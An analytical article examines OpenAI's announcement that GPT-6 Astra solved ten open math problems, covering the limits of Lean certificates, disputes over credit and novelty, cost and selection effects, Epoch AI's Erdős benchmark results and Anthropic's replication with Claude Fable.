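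Comparator leaves two gaps for the user to close. First, if a challenge deliberately leaves a definition open, Comparator checks only that the solution supplies an object of the right type. In an example on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the task is to supply a number called "large" and prove that it exceeds 37, and 38 passes. Second, most users download a ready-built copy of Mathlib, and Comparator's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, warns that this is safe only if they trust that nobody has altered Mathlib's definitions.

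Comparator also can't check whether the challenge is a correct translation of the original problem. In this release, OpenAI supplied both the challenges and the solutions. The repository describes the results as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents reviewed them. In May, by contrast, OpenAI sent a proof about distances between points in the plane to outside mathematicians before publishing it, and nine of them signed a companion paper. According to noze, certificates replaced that review in August.

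### From a sentence to a formal statement

The bound on formulas for the permanent shows what a reader has to compare. The abstract of OpenAI's manuscript states it in a few words: formulas require Ω(n⁴/log n) leaves. Written out, the claim has the form

there are numbers c > 0 and N such that, for every n ≥ N, every formula that computes the n × n permanent has at least c · n⁴/log n leaves.

The chapter itself gives c = 1/128 and N = 32, with logarithms to base 2. A formal version can go wrong in several places:

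- **The order of the conditions.** If "for every n" came before "there is a number c > 0", c could depend on n. The theorem would then be trivial, because a small enough c exists for each n.
- **The number system.** The abstract does not name one. Anthropic's proof of the same bound, *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, specifies fields of characteristic zero, in which adding 1 to itself never gives 0. Some restriction is necessary for this proof, which can fail in number systems where certain large factorials equal 0.
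- **The leaves.** Anthropic's theorem counts leaves labelled with variables or constants. OpenAI's counts only those labelled with variables, which is a stronger claim.
- **The definition of a formula.** If the definition accidentally excluded every formula that computes the permanent, the theorem would be true but empty.

The theorem on the closest vector problem could also be misstated in Lean. Unless the exponent's type is specified, Lean can treat the 1/400 in n^(1/400) as whole-number division and round it down to 0. The factor would then be n⁰ = 1, and the theorem would show only that finding the exact answer is NP-hard, which van Emde Boas proved in 1981. Formalizing this theorem also requires defining algorithms and their running time, which the bound on formulas does not.

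Lean would accept a correct proof of any of these weaker statements, so only a reader can catch the mistake. noze reported no such statements in OpenAI's files, but did not claim to judge the mathematics.

Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a problem of Paul Erdős, number 741 in Bloom's catalogue, that refers to the "density" of a set without specifying which definition applies. An AI agent disproved the statement for one definition and proved it for another. The problem is still open for a third.

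### Novelty and credit

Even a correct proof of the right statement may not be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE's report on the August release. Weil withdrew the claim after it emerged that the model had found the solutions in published papers, which valid Lean certificates would not have revealed.

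OpenAI also changed a claim about novelty in its August announcement. Scientific American reported that the company originally said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. OpenAI later removed this claim about other mathematicians' work and claimed only to have solved each problem or made substantial progress on it.

For the four results in theoretical computer science, the original wording is defensible if "progress" means a better published record. The most recent of the earlier records, Yuen's 2016 theorem on entangled games, was barely ten years old. But a record can stay the same while people develop the ideas needed to improve it, and one of the complaints in Scientific American was based on this.

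That complaint came from Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge. OpenAI had constructed a non-sofic group, one that finite permutation groups cannot approximate in a certain sense. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, so Fournier-Facio thought researchers had not reached a stalemate. Fournier-Facio also thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript, and blamed "the big PR machine" for the exaggeration. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

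Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, made a more serious accusation about the manuscript itself. The chapter on sphere packing relies on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016 but, according to Scientific American, presents it as original. Miller considered this effectively plagiarism and said that it "points to research misconduct". The chapter's introduction credits Miller and four others with finding the best packing in dimension 24, so the dispute is only about credit for the 2016 argument.

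An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and is "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The spokesperson also promised small updates to the manuscript. This reply does not directly address Miller's accusation, which was about credit. The announcement's new wording does respond to Fournier-Facio's complaint.

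Neither complaint concerns the results on codes, the permanent, the closest vector problem or entangled games. The disagreements over those results were milder, and were about whether the circuit bound was a routine use of classical techniques, who first improved the bound on binary codes, and how clearly the chapter on games explains its main idea.

In June, mathematicians had warned of such disputes in the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. One risk it lists is that models will produce results without citing the human work they build on. OpenAI mentions the declaration in its announcement and argues that nobody should claim human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely. That principle about authorship does not ensure that the proof credits its sources.

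The release does acknowledge some work by others. The repository credits two earlier Lean projects on sphere packing, and OpenAI contacted their authors. The chapter on Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about groups and operator algebras, mentions a counterexample that Shuoxing Zhou found independently. Zhou had some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model already available to the public.

### What the $2,000 leaves out

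OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per result on average. Simon Willison (2026) misread the $2,000 as the cost of each problem. The estimate uses the prices developers pay for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that Astra cost about twice as much once released, so the total would be about $4,000 at Astra's prices.

The estimate covers only the search for the successful proofs. It leaves out the cost of training the model, the unsuccessful attempts, the preparation of the manuscripts and the formalisation in Lean, which ran for one week according to the repository. Formalisation can be a larger task than finding the proof. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's May proof about distances in the plane took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that nobody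 had yet formalised.

The number of failures matters most for judging the model. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company "did try other major problems without success", though it had not spent much on each. The blogger thezvi includes the remark in a collection of reactions in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Astra's success rate would be 50% if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, but 1% if it had tried 1,000. At $200 per problem, trying 1,000 would have cost $200,000.

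In a 2026 lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarise, the mathematician Terence Tao objected that companies announce their models' successes but not their failures, and often do not disclose the number of attempts or their cost. He also said that they do not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much human guidance the model received. OpenAI published a cost estimate but not the prompts or the number of failures, as Willison pointed out on the day of the release.

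### A fixed list of problems

Despite these gaps, many mathematicians regard such results as a major change. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". But measuring a model's success rate requires choosing the problems before knowing which ones it can solve.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected 68 statements from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and required that a solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and no internet access or human guidance. A problem counted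 as solved only if Comparator accepted a Lean proof or disproof.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different settings, and these raised its total to five:

| Problem | Question | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
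|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 (in the 3% score) | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if each finite part becomes two-colourable after deleting very few edges? | Not if "very few" grows slowly enough | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (in the 3% score) | Take all sums of two different members of a set of n numbers. Does the number of primes dividing these sums always grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
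| 1 | If all subsets of a set of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges for its size contain every tree with a given number of vertices? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the maximum number of edges in a graph that avoids some two-colourable pattern grow like n to any given fractional power from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

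Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n positive integers whose subsets all have different sums. The powers of two are the natural example, and in {1, 2, 4, 8} the largest member is half of 2⁴. Astra showed that the largest member of such a set can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ, which disproves a conjecture of Erdős.

Astra first disproved this conjecture in the benchmark run, but the solution did not count towards the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI measured Astra's spending at Sol's lower prices. The attempts that reached the limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and excluded this solution because, at $405, it was over the limit. With a limit of about $550, the score would have been 3 out of 68.

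Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. OpenAI reports an average of $200 per result, or about $400 at Astra's prices. Most of the difference comes from the 66 failures in the benchmark, which OpenAI's figure does not include. The two successful attempts cost only $218 and $247, including the formalisation. The additional attempts were even more expensive. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 across all attempts to reach the five solutions, and 172 completed attempts at 56 other problems produced no solutions.

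The 3% score could also understate Astra's mathematical ability. A model that finds a correct argument but can't formalise it within the budget gets no credit. The list also leaves out the three Erdős problems that Astra had just solved, because Bloom drew it up after OpenAI's release. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two of these, numbers 146 and 183, as famous in their fields and call their solution part of "a watershed moment".

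Astra does far better on problems with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the released model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, another of Epoch AI's benchmarks. Near-perfect results on difficult questions that people have already answered are therefore weak evidence of how often a model will solve an open problem.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had already solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 originally unsolved problems, according to its web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. This 25% is not comparable with the 3% score, because it includes solutions found by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts. But it does show that the score did not indicate how many of the problems AI could solve with more effort.

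### The repetition with Claude Fable

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, tested whether the company's model Claude Fable could solve the same ten problems. Within a day, it had solved five: the problems on the permanent, entangled games and the closest vector problem, as well as Connes's rigidity conjecture and Ehrhart's volume conjecture. The five did not include the bounds on codes. Alpöge said that Fable had worked autonomously from a generic prompt, without internet access, and that he had taken care to keep OpenAI's answers from leaking to it.

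The proofs support this account. Alpöge reported that the two models found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture, on the volume of certain convex bodies. Anthropic's published proofs also do not always establish everything in OpenAI's chapter on the same problem. Its proof on entangled games takes a different route from OpenAI's but gives no explicit rate of decay, and its proof on the permanent covers formulas but not circuits.

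The AI critic Gary Marcus took the repetition as evidence that OpenAI had exaggerated, since it "didn't even have a control group". The mathematician Elliot Glazer also suspected that Astra was not a great advance on Sol and that the ten results reflected a concerted effort to get the most out of the model. In support of these doubts, a comment quoted by thezvi reports that both Sol and Fable have since proved, in their ordinary chat interfaces, that non-sofic groups exist.

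thezvi draws a different conclusion, comparing the repetition to the search for security flaws in software. Many models can find a flaw once someone points them to the right few lines of code, but far fewer can find it in a whole program. Alpöge did not need to give Fable any mathematical hints for a similar advantage to arise. OpenAI had already sorted the problems that a model could solve from those that Astra had failed on, so Alpöge could avoid spending time on the failures.

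This sorting may affect the results a great deal. Fable solved half of the problems on OpenAI's list, but Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none of the 68 problems in Bloom's benchmark. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the benchmark also required Lean proofs and set a limit of $300.

OpenAI's list also cannot show which model is stronger. OpenAI included only problems that Astra had solved, so Astra's score is necessarily ten out of ten, and any problem that Fable could solve and Astra could not would be missing. The repetition does show that a model from another company could already prove several of these theorems, so the ability to prove them was not unique to Astra.

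Epoch AI's results are better evidence of a difference between the models. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, while each of the other models had one attempt at each problem and failed. This is good evidence that Astra has an advantage on these two problems, though part of that advantage may be in writing Lean proofs. The repeated attempts matter because a score of two problems to zero could easily be luck. If two equally good models had solved two problems between them, there would be about a one in four chance that Astra had solved both.

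The gap looks modest across a broader range of tests. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra 166 on the group's general index of AI capabilities, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics index. A more direct comparison would give all three models every problem that OpenAI tried before August, including the failures, with the same budget for each, but OpenAI's announcement names only the ten that Astra solved.
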